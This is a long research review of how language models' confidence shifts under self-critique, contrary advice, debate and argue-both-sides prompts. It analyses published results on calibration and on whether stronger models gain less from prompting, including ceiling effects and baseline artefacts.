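In most self-critique experiments, the model can see the answer it gave earlier. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, hid that answer in half of their conditions and measured the model's confidence before and after it received advice. Just seeing its own answer made Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, more confident. When it couldn't see its answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence far more than it should have.

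### Advice with the earlier answer shown or hidden

Gemma answered two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The researchers set the wrong options far enough from the correct ones that Gemma was right about three-quarters of the time. They then asked each question again in a new prompt that included the earlier exchange, with Gemma's answer either shown or replaced by "xx".

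The new prompt also described another language model and gave its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. This adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's earlier answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced with "xx". The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could pair any advice with any accuracy. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, after correcting for calibration.

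They compared Gemma with an ideal Bayesian observer. If a model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, its confidence should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With p at 0.80 and a at 0.70, this gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. If the adviser's answer is blank, confidence should stay at 0.80. The table gives the average of Gemma's final confidence in its earlier answer minus the ideal observer's, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

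| Advice | Earlier answer hidden | Earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When the advice was blank and Gemma's earlier answer was hidden, the new prompt in effect asked the question again, neutrally. Gemma's average confidence didn't change, although, judging from the published averages, it changed about one answer in eight. When the advice was blank but Gemma could see its earlier answer, its confidence rose by 21 points and it never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

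Contrary advice had the opposite effect when the answer was hidden. It left Gemma's confidence 30 points too low on average, and the typical change was 2.58 times the ideal observer's. If a model starts at 0.80 confidence and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, its confidence should fall by 17 points and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to about 0.37, so it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, confidence changed by close to the right amount, 1.095 times the ideal.

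Gemma deferred even to an adviser it had been told was no better than a coin toss. An ideal observer switches answers only if its own confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. With a 50% adviser, Gemma switched more than half the time when its initial confidence was below 0.77. The threshold was 0.92 for a 60% adviser and 0.96 for a 70% adviser.

When Gemma could see its own answer, contrary advice still left it slightly overconfident, by 0.086. It changed its answer 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Seeing its answer boosted Gemma's confidence, but after subtracting that boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that it still reacted to the advice about twice as strongly as it should have. These two errors partly cancelled out, so the small overconfidence doesn't mean that Gemma weighed the advice well.

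On an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, Gemma changed only 8.8% of its own visible answers but 74.5% of those the researchers had swapped for the wrong number, so it wasn't simply copying the visible answer. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it as often as when it couldn't see any answer. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. GPT-4o overreacted to contrary advice too, but the researchers couldn't make that comparison for o1-preview because its token probabilities weren't available.

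Later work supports the ownership effect. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models answers to MMLU questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on the measure of confidence. Each model rated all four options for a question, so most of these answers were wrong. The effect was smaller in the larger model of each family when confidence was measured by token probability, but larger in the larger model when Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models stated their confidence as a percentage.

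### Arguing before and after committing to an answer

An argue-both-sides prompt resembles the hidden condition, because the model writes objections before it has given an answer. A self-critique prompt resembles the shown condition. Arguing before answering may therefore lower a model's confidence more than arguing afterwards. This is an inference, because Gemma received advice and wrote no arguments of its own. A researcher could test it by comparing the same instruction placed before and after the answer.

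The lopsided reaction to advice also suggests how balanced arguments could produce a forced loss of confidence, since a model may not weigh both sides equally. Suppose a model has 0.80 confidence in its answer and considers one argument for it and one against, each as informative as advice from someone who is right 70% of the time. An ideal observer would end at 0.80. A model that overreacts by Gemma's average ratios would end at about 0.67 if the supporting argument comes first and about 0.59 if it comes last.

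A model may not treat its own arguments this way. Contrary advice signals that somebody disagrees, and Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models defer too much to such signals. An objection the model writes on request doesn't signal that anyone disagrees. The averages also combine right and wrong first answers, so they don't show how much confidence Gemma lost in the right ones. A visible answer doesn't fully protect a model either, since Llama 3 8B gave up nearly a third of its right answers after an expression of doubt.

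### Confidence in winning a debate

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found that debating made models more sure of themselves, even though they had to read the case against their position. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debated six policy motions over three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances should average 50%.

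| Set-up | Average after opening speech | Average after closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Prompt to consider losing | 67.0% | 70.1% |

Average confidence rose by 11 points when models debated copies of themselves, although there was no reason to expect either side to have an advantage. It also rose when the models were told that the odds were even.

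The prompt in the last row is the closest to arguing both sides. It instructs the model to think through why it would win, "but also explicitly consider why your opponent could win". This cut the rise in confidence to about 3 points but did not reverse it. Rewriting the task from a third-person perspective left a rise of 5.7 points, and telling models that they faced a highly skilled debater, when the opponent was really another copy, left a rise of 6.7 points.

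These numbers describe confidence in winning, which differs from confidence in a fact. A debater defends an assigned side and can expect to win with a claim it thinks is false. Its chances depend on its opponent and the judge. The policy motions also had no correct answer, so a higher bet did not mean the model had become surer of something true. Each model bet right after writing its own speech and before reading its opponent's speech from that round, which may also have encouraged high bets.

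A bet above 50% was sometimes reasonable. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the debates that AI judges decided, so a model on that side had grounds for confidence, and its opponent had equally good grounds for doubt. The evidence of overconfidence is that the two sides' bets averaged more than 50%, which no imbalance between the sides can justify.

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) used debate on questions with known answers, which makes it more relevant to knowledge. Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, worked through 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and the other looked for flaws in its reasoning. If they disagreed, the first could defend its answer or change it. If they still disagreed, the second could reply once more.

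Models that defended an answer against criticism did not lower their stated confidence in it. Those that changed their answer often became more confident in the new one. Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. Where the models had disagreed, it changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

This suggests that reasoning models can face an objection to a right answer without losing confidence in it. But the prompt may have hidden some doubt, because it told the model that answered first to be confident. Vamosi added that instruction after early trials in which the models overthought the questions and doubted their answers. The objections also came from a different model, whose disagreement was some evidence of an error, unlike an objection that a model writes on instruction.

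### One-sided reasoning raises confidence too

Step-by-step reasoning can increase a model's confidence even without an opposing argument. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU, asking for either the answer letter alone or at least three steps of reasoning followed by the letter. With reasoning, the token probability of the chosen option rose in all seven models. It rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, so better accuracy can't explain the whole increase.

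Even on questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, calibration error was higher with reasoning in every model, rising from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o and from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B. Fu and colleagues suggest that reasoning which supports an option makes the model more likely to predict that option next, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In one example, a model reasoned badly and contradicted itself about the symptoms of anaphylaxis but still chose the right answer. Its confidence was about 10 points higher than when it answered without reasoning.

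This complicates comparisons between prompts. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 under a plain prompt, 0.95 after step-by-step reasoning and 0.85 after arguing both sides. Arguing both sides appears to lower confidence by 10 percentage points if the baseline is step-by-step reasoning, but raises it by five if the baseline is the plain prompt. The apparent drop may only mean that a balanced reply inflated confidence less than a one-sided reply did.

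Using the Martingale Score, He and colleagues also found that reasoning mostly pushed models' beliefs further in the direction they already leaned. If models usually become overconfident as they reason, a prompt that slightly lowers their confidence can improve calibration.

### What people gain from considering the opposite

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general knowledge questions with two possible answers. Before choosing, participants listed reasons for and against each answer, which is almost exactly what a model is asked to do when prompted to argue both sides. Their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did under ordinary instructions, mainly because they were less overconfident.

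In another experiment, participants chose an answer before writing any reasons. Some then wrote a reason for their choice, some wrote a reason against it, and others wrote one of each. Only writing a reason against it improved calibration. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people tend to look for evidence for an answer they have chosen and neglect evidence against it. Asking them for supporting reasons therefore adds little that they wouldn't have thought of anyway.

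Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found in *Considering the Opposite* that a specific instruction reduces bias more than a general one. They showed mixed evidence about capital punishment to people with strong views on it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them from favouring the studies they agreed with. It helped more to have them ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Language models may also need a specific instruction, since a general one to consider being wrong hardly changed their Martingale Scores.

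Asking people for too many alternatives can increase the bias it is meant to reduce. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. Participants who had to list ten ways a historical event might have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than those who had to list two. Thinking of ten was hard, and the participants seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have ended differently.

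If something similar happened in a language model, a long series of weak objections would make it more confident in its answer. But a model has no obvious equivalent of the feeling of effort, and argument length made little difference on average in Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment. The models in that experiment, however, read finished arguments and didn't have to struggle to think of more.

The research on people is a reason to try such prompts, but not evidence that they work on models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes reflecting on why one might be wrong as one of the most useful general remedies for human overconfidence. It suggests that prompts or training that encourage self-criticism could help models too, but did not test this. The participants in the human experiments also started out overconfident. The same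 loss of confidence would have worsened the calibration of someone who was already well calibrated or underconfident.

### Showing the options

Researchers have tested milder ways of making a model consider alternatives. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave six models 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, either with no options or with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. Showing the options reduced calibration error in every model.

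| Model | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | Calibration error without options | Calibration error with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |

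Calibration error fell by about the same absolute amount, between 0.41 and 0.45, for all six models in Chhikara's study. Chhikara concludes that larger models gained most, which is true in relative terms, since GPT-4o's error fell by 92% and Llama 3 8B's by 55%. GPT-4o ended up nearly perfectly calibrated because it started with a smaller error.

The options included the right answer, so accuracy rose by about 40 points. Even if GPT-4o's confidence hadn't changed, that rise would have closed most of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The improvement in calibration therefore doesn't show that considering wrong answers made the models less confident.

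GPT-4o kept a larger share of its right answers than Llama 3 8B when shown wrong options, although Chhikara also describes larger models as more prone to distraction. GPT-4o lost 137 of roughly 1,520 right answers (9%), while Llama 3 8B lost 62 of roughly 207 (30%). Changes from right to wrong made up 8.0% of GPT-4o's changed results, compared with 4.4% for Llama 3 8B, but GPT-4o had far more right answers to lose.

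On an ordinary multiple-choice test, the plain prompt already lists the options, so any benefit from an argue-both-sides prompt has to come from the arguments.

### Explanations as a measure of confidence

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, used arguments in another way. They reasoned that people are confident in an answer when it has a likely explanation and no other answer has a reasonable one. Their method has a model write several explanations for a question. For each explanation, the model estimates how likely it is to follow logically from the question, and these estimates become weights that add up to one. The model then reads each explanation separately and assigns a probability to each option. The final confidence in option a is

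confidence(a) = Σ wₙ × pₙ(a)

where wₙ is the weight of explanation n and pₙ(a) is the probability of option a after reading it. Suppose a model writes two explanations for the fencing question. One says that a thrust drives the blade in, has a weight of 0.75 and leads the model to give "puncture wound" 95%. The other says that fencing swords are blunt, has a weight of 0.25 and leads it to give "puncture wound" 20%. The final confidence in "puncture wound" is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 76%.

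Becker and Soatto tested the method on five sets of questions, using five explanations per question. With GPT-4 Turbo, the chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one averaged 85.9%, compared with 80.1% for repeated sampling with step-by-step reasoning, the best of the four standard measures they tested. Average calibration error was about the same, so the method did not bring confidence closer to accuracy overall.

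The older GPT-3.5 gained much less, going from 78.9% to 80.0%. On CommonSenseQA, the source of the fencing question, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than with its plain token probabilities, while GPT-4 Turbo improved from 75.5% to 87.5%. This is only one pair of models, but the more capable one gained more from explanations.

Two features of the method may protect right answers. A wrong option gets support only if the model happens to write an explanation that favours it, whereas an argue-both-sides prompt guarantees every option a supporting argument. Each explanation is also in a separate context, so a persuasive bad one can't affect how the model reads the others. Weighting the explanations helps as well. When GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for right and wrong answers, it assigned both kinds about the same likelihood, but its estimates of whether they followed from the question identified some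 of the bad ones.

Counterarguments combined with other aids sometimes help, but not always. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) had a model generate a counterargument to a passage, an explanation of the passage and a statement of its goal. They turned each into a question to help the model identify the passage's logical fallacy. With all three questions, ranked by confidence, GPT-3.5 was better calibrated than with a plain prompt, and GPT-4's accuracy on one set of passages rose from 60% to 84%.

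The counterargument question helped least of the three. Jeong and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 named the right fallacy without help but a wrong one after any of the questions. In one, the counterargument question brought up regional differences and data manipulation, although the passage was about a mistaken causal claim. A true but irrelevant consideration can evidently mislead a model, just as a false one can.

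### Hard questions and easy ones

Whether a model is overconfident to begin with depends heavily on how hard the question is. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but all except Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, were underconfident on easier science questions and on reading comprehension from the SAT, a US college admission test.

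People show this pattern too, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect. It arises at least partly because confidence changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes, so accuracy falls much further than confidence as questions get harder and rises above it as they get easier.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty of the question. Each prompt gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. On average, the models put the probability of being within one year at 34.2%, but it was actually 9.6%. They put the probability of being within 20 years at 80.5%, but it was actually 92.0%.

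Suppose that considering the other side lowers a model's confidence by 10 points on every question. The average overconfidence on the hardest LifeEval questions would shrink from about 25 points to 15, while the underconfidence on the easiest ones would grow from about 12 points to 22. The same prompt would improve calibration on hard questions but worsen it on easy ones, where the lost confidence was justified.

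A better prompt would lower a model's confidence only when the objections were good. Easy questions should produce weak objections, and a model that recognised them as weak could become more confident in its answer. The harm occurs when the model lowers its confidence regardless of how weak the objections are.

Stronger models may also have less overconfidence to correct. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence, close to their real chance of being right, 54.2%. The six chat models averaged 66.5% confidence, against a real chance of 52.8%. A 10-point drop would have removed most of the chat models' excess confidence but left the reasoning models underconfident by nearly 11 points. The reasoning models' confidence also tracked difficulty better. Their overconfidence would differ by about 8 points between two questions whose best achievable success rates were 50 points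 apart, compared with 37 points for the chat models.

LifeEval is an unusual task, and some models may have seen the life tables in training. But the effect of debate on the causal questions depended on difficulty in a similar way, with accuracy rising more on harder questions. Qwen3 gained 2.5 points on the easiest of the three levels, from 93.8%, and 8.8 points on the hardest, from 71.5%. DeepSeek-R1 gained 4.0 points on the easiest level and 12.1 on the hardest. Even the easiest questions improved on average, so considering the other side doesn't have to lower a model's accuracy on them, though it helps less than on harder ones.

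## Whether stronger models gain less from prompting

The scores that Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy published give little support to the idea that more capable models gain less from being prompted to argue both sides. The small models' average gain comes from one task on which the plain prompt barely worked, and the large models' low average comes from one of the two models in that group. The suggestion that arguing both sides lowers a capable model's confidence was an attempt to explain why such models seemed to gain less.

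### The comparison by size

A prompting gain is a model's score with a given prompt minus its score with the plain prompt. Argument Generation's average gain over nine tasks was 4.66 points in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, 4.94 points in models with 7 or 8 billion, and only 0.45 points in the two largest models, Llama 3 70B and Aya 35B. The table breaks these averages down for every model except Aya, using the published scores.

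| Model | Plain average | Gain over all nine tasks | Gain on DiFair | Gain over the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 48.7% | +0.3 | +42.4 | −4.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 42.7% | +5.3 | +55.4 | −1.0 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 53.1% | +8.4 | +46.4 | +3.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 54.7% | +2.5 | +55.8 | −4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.6% | +7.6 | +20.9 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | +5.0 | +36.4 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.5% | +4.3 | +1.1 | +4.7 |
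| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | +4.1 | −2.5 | +4.9 |

The first three rows average 4.67 and the next three 5.02, close to the published figures. The paper counts GPT-4o mini as a medium-sized model, though OpenAI has not disclosed its size. GPT-4o mini had the highest plain average of the nine models, so it is more relevant to a claim about capable models than its size category suggests. It gained almost as much as the small models did.

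DiFair, one of the two bias tests, accounts for the small models' gain. With the plain prompt, both Gemma models scored 0% on it, Phi-3 scored 6% and Qwen2 1.5B scored 10%. Gemma 7B got 69% on CommonSenseQA with a plain prompt, so its zero on DiFair probably reflects how it responded to that prompt more than what it knew. Almost any change that produced usable answers would have looked like a large gain. Chain-of-thought raised Phi-3's score to 72%, above the 52% it reached with Argument Generation.

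The three small models gained an average of 48.05 points on DiFair and lost an average of 0.76 on the other eight tasks:

(48.05 + 8 × (−0.76)) / 9 = 4.67

Without DiFair, their gain therefore becomes a loss of about 0.8 points. The gain for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models falls to 0.9 points, and this remaining gain depends on another strange baseline. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Mistral 7B scored 8% with the plain prompt but 56% with chain-of-thought. Leaving out both tasks for all three models turns their average gain into a loss of 0.1 points.

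When prompted to argue both sides, Llama 3 70B gained 4.33 points over all nine tasks. The two largest models gained an average of only 0.45, which means Aya 35B lost about 3.4. Aya lost more, 4.4 points, with chain-of-thought, which does not involve arguing against anything. Something about long written answers seems to have hurt this model.

The strong models' gains also depend on a few tasks. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini each improved by about 25 points on the free-text version of TruthfulQA, which accounts for well over half of their average gains. GPT-4o mini judged the answers on that task, including its own. On Formal Fallacies, where a model decides whether an argument is valid, eight of the nine models scored exactly 53.20% with the plain prompt. They probably gave the same answer to every question, which makes the gains of 9.6 points for Llama 3 70B and 16.0 for GPT-4o mini hard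 to interpret.

Without DiFair and these two tasks, Llama 3 70B gained 0.5 points, GPT-4o mini lost 0.4 and the three small models lost an average of 1.7. These figures are no better a measure of the prompt's true effect than the figures for all tasks, because choosing which tasks to drop after seeing the scores can bias the results. But they show that the ranking by size changes easily when tasks are dropped.

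The scores also likely contain a copying error. On IBM-30K, the argument-rating task, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 1.5B have identical scores to two decimal places with all four prompts, which is unlikely to be a coincidence for models of such different sizes. The scores don't show which set is correct. If Qwen2's gain were off by 10 points, the small-model average would change by about 0.4.

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy also compared Argument Generation with chain-of-thought, which avoids some of the failures of the plain prompt. Argument Generation's average advantage was 2.92 points for small models, 2.33 for medium ones and 0.95 for large ones. But the small-model average comes almost entirely from Gemma 2B, which had an advantage of 8.8 points. For Phi-3 and Qwen2 1.5B, the two methods scored within a point of each other. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini each had an advantage of about one point.

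### What could make a gain shrink

Even if a stronger model gains less from a prompt, it may not have lost confidence. There are four possible explanations for a smaller gain, and each implies something different about the model's answers.

| Explanation | What happens to right answers | What the scores should show |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The model keeps them | The gain shrinks in points, but the prompt still removes a similar share of the errors |
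| Cost of revision | The model loses no larger a share than a weaker model does | The net gain falls as starting accuracy rises |
| Baseline artefact | Nothing in particular | Models with low plain scores appear to gain most |
| Interference | The model loses answers that it would have kept with a comparable prompt | The score falls below that of a control with the same room to reason |

The 2024 conjecture requires interference that is worse in stronger models. The other three explanations can operate at the same time and can produce the same overall pattern without interference.

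### Little room left to improve

A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. Education researchers often allow for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the share of errors removed. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) recommends a similar correction for tests of how language models update forecasts as they receive more evidence.

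This correction changes how to interpret the experiment most often summed up as showing that strong models don't need prompts. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a rule-heavy prompt called Sculpting. Sculpting told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and must use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, with no outside common sense.

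| Model | Problems | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Sculpting | Errors removed by chain-of-thought | Errors removed by Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 42% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% | 39% | 0% |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by five points on each of the older models and by 2.4 points on GPT-5, but it removed about the same share of errors each time, which is consistent with a ceiling effect. Sculpting, by contrast, lost all of its benefit on GPT-5, even though there were still 79 errors to fix.

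When a model's accuracy is already near 100%, a small gain can remove most of its remaining errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tests models on questions from the US law school admission test with and without extended reasoning, a mode in which a model thinks at length before answering. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 95.5% to 98.8%, cutting its error rate from 4.5% to 1.2%. The model corrected 38 wrong answers and missed three questions it had answered correctly without the mode. Claude Opus 4 went from 95.4% to 97.9%, correcting 33 answers and losing seven. Few right answers became wrong for either model, but neither was instructed to argue for the wrong ones.

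Gains sometimes shrink faster than the room for improvement. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports that chain-of-thought added 16 points to a starting score of 63% but only two points to a starting score of 90%, removing 43% of the errors in the first case and 20% in the second. The errors left at 90% may have been harder to fix. A prompt can also become redundant, because newer models often write out intermediate steps without being told to. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) explains the declining value of chain-of-thought this way, based on tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K alone.

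A ceiling effect does not explain the 0.45-point average gain in the 2024 study. The two largest models averaged 64.5% and 62.6% with plain prompts, leaving more than 35 points of room to improve. Ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys may have put some of those points out of reach, but a half-point gain did not bring the models close to any plausible limit. A ceiling may matter more on CommonSenseQA, where Aya started at 86%, though scores there fell.

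### The cost of revising answers that are mostly right

Revision can lower a strong model's accuracy simply because the model starts with more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones, as the break-even accuracy shows. Yang and colleagues tested this on a range of models by asking each question a second time.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Retention | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 81.3% → 84.0% | 95.6% | 33.8% |
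| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% → 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 95.7% → 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 65.3% → 65.6% | 89.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 84.3% → 82.3% | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 82.6% → 83.4% | 98.2% | 13.5% |

On GSM8K, the stronger GPT model lost accuracy while the weaker one gained it. Yet GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers than GPT-3.5 did. If a model starting at GPT-3.5's 81.3% had GPT-4 Turbo's retention and repair rates, its accuracy would rise to

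0.813 × 0.968 + 0.187 × 0.239 = 0.832

or 83.2%. The same behaviour would therefore help the weaker model and hurt the stronger one.

High accuracy does not always make revision harmful. Qwen2.5-72B started above GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K but kept almost every right answer, so a repair rate of only 7.5% still produced a small gain. Larger models also don't reliably retain more of their right answers. From the smaller to the larger Llama 3 model, retention rose from 91.7% to 97.3% on GSM8K but fell slightly on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. In DeepSeek's models, retention on BoolQ fell from 98.8% at 7 billion parameters to 89.9% at 67 billion, mostly because the smaller model changed almost none of its answers, right or wrong.

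The repair rate may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Three models each attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then tried to correct their wrong answers. DeepSeek-Chat, which was right 94.0% of the time, repaired five of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5, at 66.4%, repaired 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku, at 70.4%, repaired 43 of 148 (29%).

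DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The gap was clearer when the models had up to three rounds to check and solve a problem again. DeepSeek's repair rate reached 20%, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Haiku, and its interval no longer overlapped with theirs.

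Li suggests that a strong model's errors are "deeper". DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly, while GPT-3.5 more often made arithmetic errors, which are easier to correct on a second attempt. But the models classified their own errors, and those labels may be unreliable. A selection effect could also explain the whole result. DeepSeek's 30 errors were on the problems that were hardest for it, whereas GPT-3.5's 168 included many that a second attempt might easily correct. Comparing the models on problems they all got wrong would help separate these explanations.

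If neither model abandoned any right answers, DeepSeek's five repairs would raise its accuracy by one percentage point and GPT-3.5's 45 would raise its accuracy by nine. Revision would make DeepSeek less accurate overall if it abandoned more than five of its 470 right answers, or about 1%. For GPT-3.5, the threshold is 45 of 332, or nearly 14%. Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many right ones either model would have abandoned.

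An argue-both-sides prompt involves no revision, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing it with a plain prompt. If a stronger model's score drops, the prompt could still have forced a loss of confidence, but the drop wouldn't show that the stronger model was more susceptible than a weaker one.

### Gains measured against their own baseline

A prompting gain is the score with the new prompt minus the score with the plain prompt, so anything that lowers the plain score raises the gain. Suppose two models would each average 60% over many tests, and the new prompt has no effect on either. On one test with the plain prompt, the first model scores 55% and the second 65% by chance. If both then score 60% with the new prompt, the model that looked weaker appears to gain five points and the one that looked stronger appears to lose five.

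The problem is familiar from medical trials. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the correlation between a change and the baseline it starts from:

correlation = (r × s₁ − s₀) / √(s₀² + s₁² − 2 × r × s₀ × s₁)

Here s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of the scores before and after, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the spread stays the same and r is 0.8, the formula gives a correlation of −0.32. Gains would then appear to shrink as baselines rise, even if the treatment did nothing. Clifton and Clifton call this correlation "purely a statistical artefact".

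In many trials of blood-pressure drugs, patients with the highest initial readings seemed to benefit most, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for them. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, the association disappeared under statistical analyses that seemed appropriate.

The statistician Oldham proposed a simple check that correlates the change with the average of the before and after scores. This treats both scores the same way, and the correlation is zero if the two sets of scores are equally spread out. Jenkins and Cardei used this check on seven models forecasting 40 questions from a prediction market. Models with better starting forecasts improved less as they received more evidence, with a correlation of −0.55. With Oldham's method, the correlation was −0.02. Measurement error accounted for only about 4% of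 the variation in the starting forecasts, so the problem can arise without much random noise.

The scores for Argument Generation are similar. Across the nine models, the correlation between the average gain and the plain average is −0.26, and with Oldham's method it is −0.04. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these averages show almost no sign that stronger models gain less.

On DiFair alone, the correlation is −0.99 for the eight models in the first table, and Oldham's method leaves it almost unchanged. Argument Generation narrowed the range of scores from 0–84% with the plain prompt to 52–81%. The weak models' gains were therefore not just a statistical artifact, but they reflect how badly the plain prompt failed.

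The baseline can even determine which of several strong models seems to benefit most. *Omanic* (2026) tests models on questions that need several linked steps, using both multiple-choice and free-answer formats, with the free answers scored by exact match.

| Model | Multiple choice, plain → chain-of-thought | Gain | Free answers, plain → chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 52.0% → 73.1% | +21.1 | 22.5% → 40.4% | +18.0 |
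| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.4% → 77.0% | +22.6 | 19.3% → 39.8% | +20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.0% → 76.7% | +14.7 | 10.2% → 44.5% | +34.3 |

The newest of the three models gained least from chain-of-thought prompting on multiple-choice questions but most on free-answer questions. In both formats the models ended up with fairly similar scores, and the size of each model's gain mostly reflects its starting score. The gains were also large, so chain-of-thought prompting was still useful for these strong models.

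### Interference with correct knowledge

CommonSenseQA is the best test for interference in the 2024 study because the plain prompt worked properly there and most models already answered most questions correctly. Chain-of-thought is a rough control because it also lets the model write before answering.

| Model | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Argument Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 69.5% | 60.0% | 54.8% |
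| Gemma 2B | 43.2% | 41.9% | 39.8% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 68.0% | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 69.3% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.8% | 67.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% | 80.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

None of these models did better with Argument Generation than with the plain prompt, and seven of the eight did worse than with chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought barely changed the scores of Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, so writing before answering can't explain the drop. Arguing both sides seems to have interfered with answers these models would otherwise have got right.

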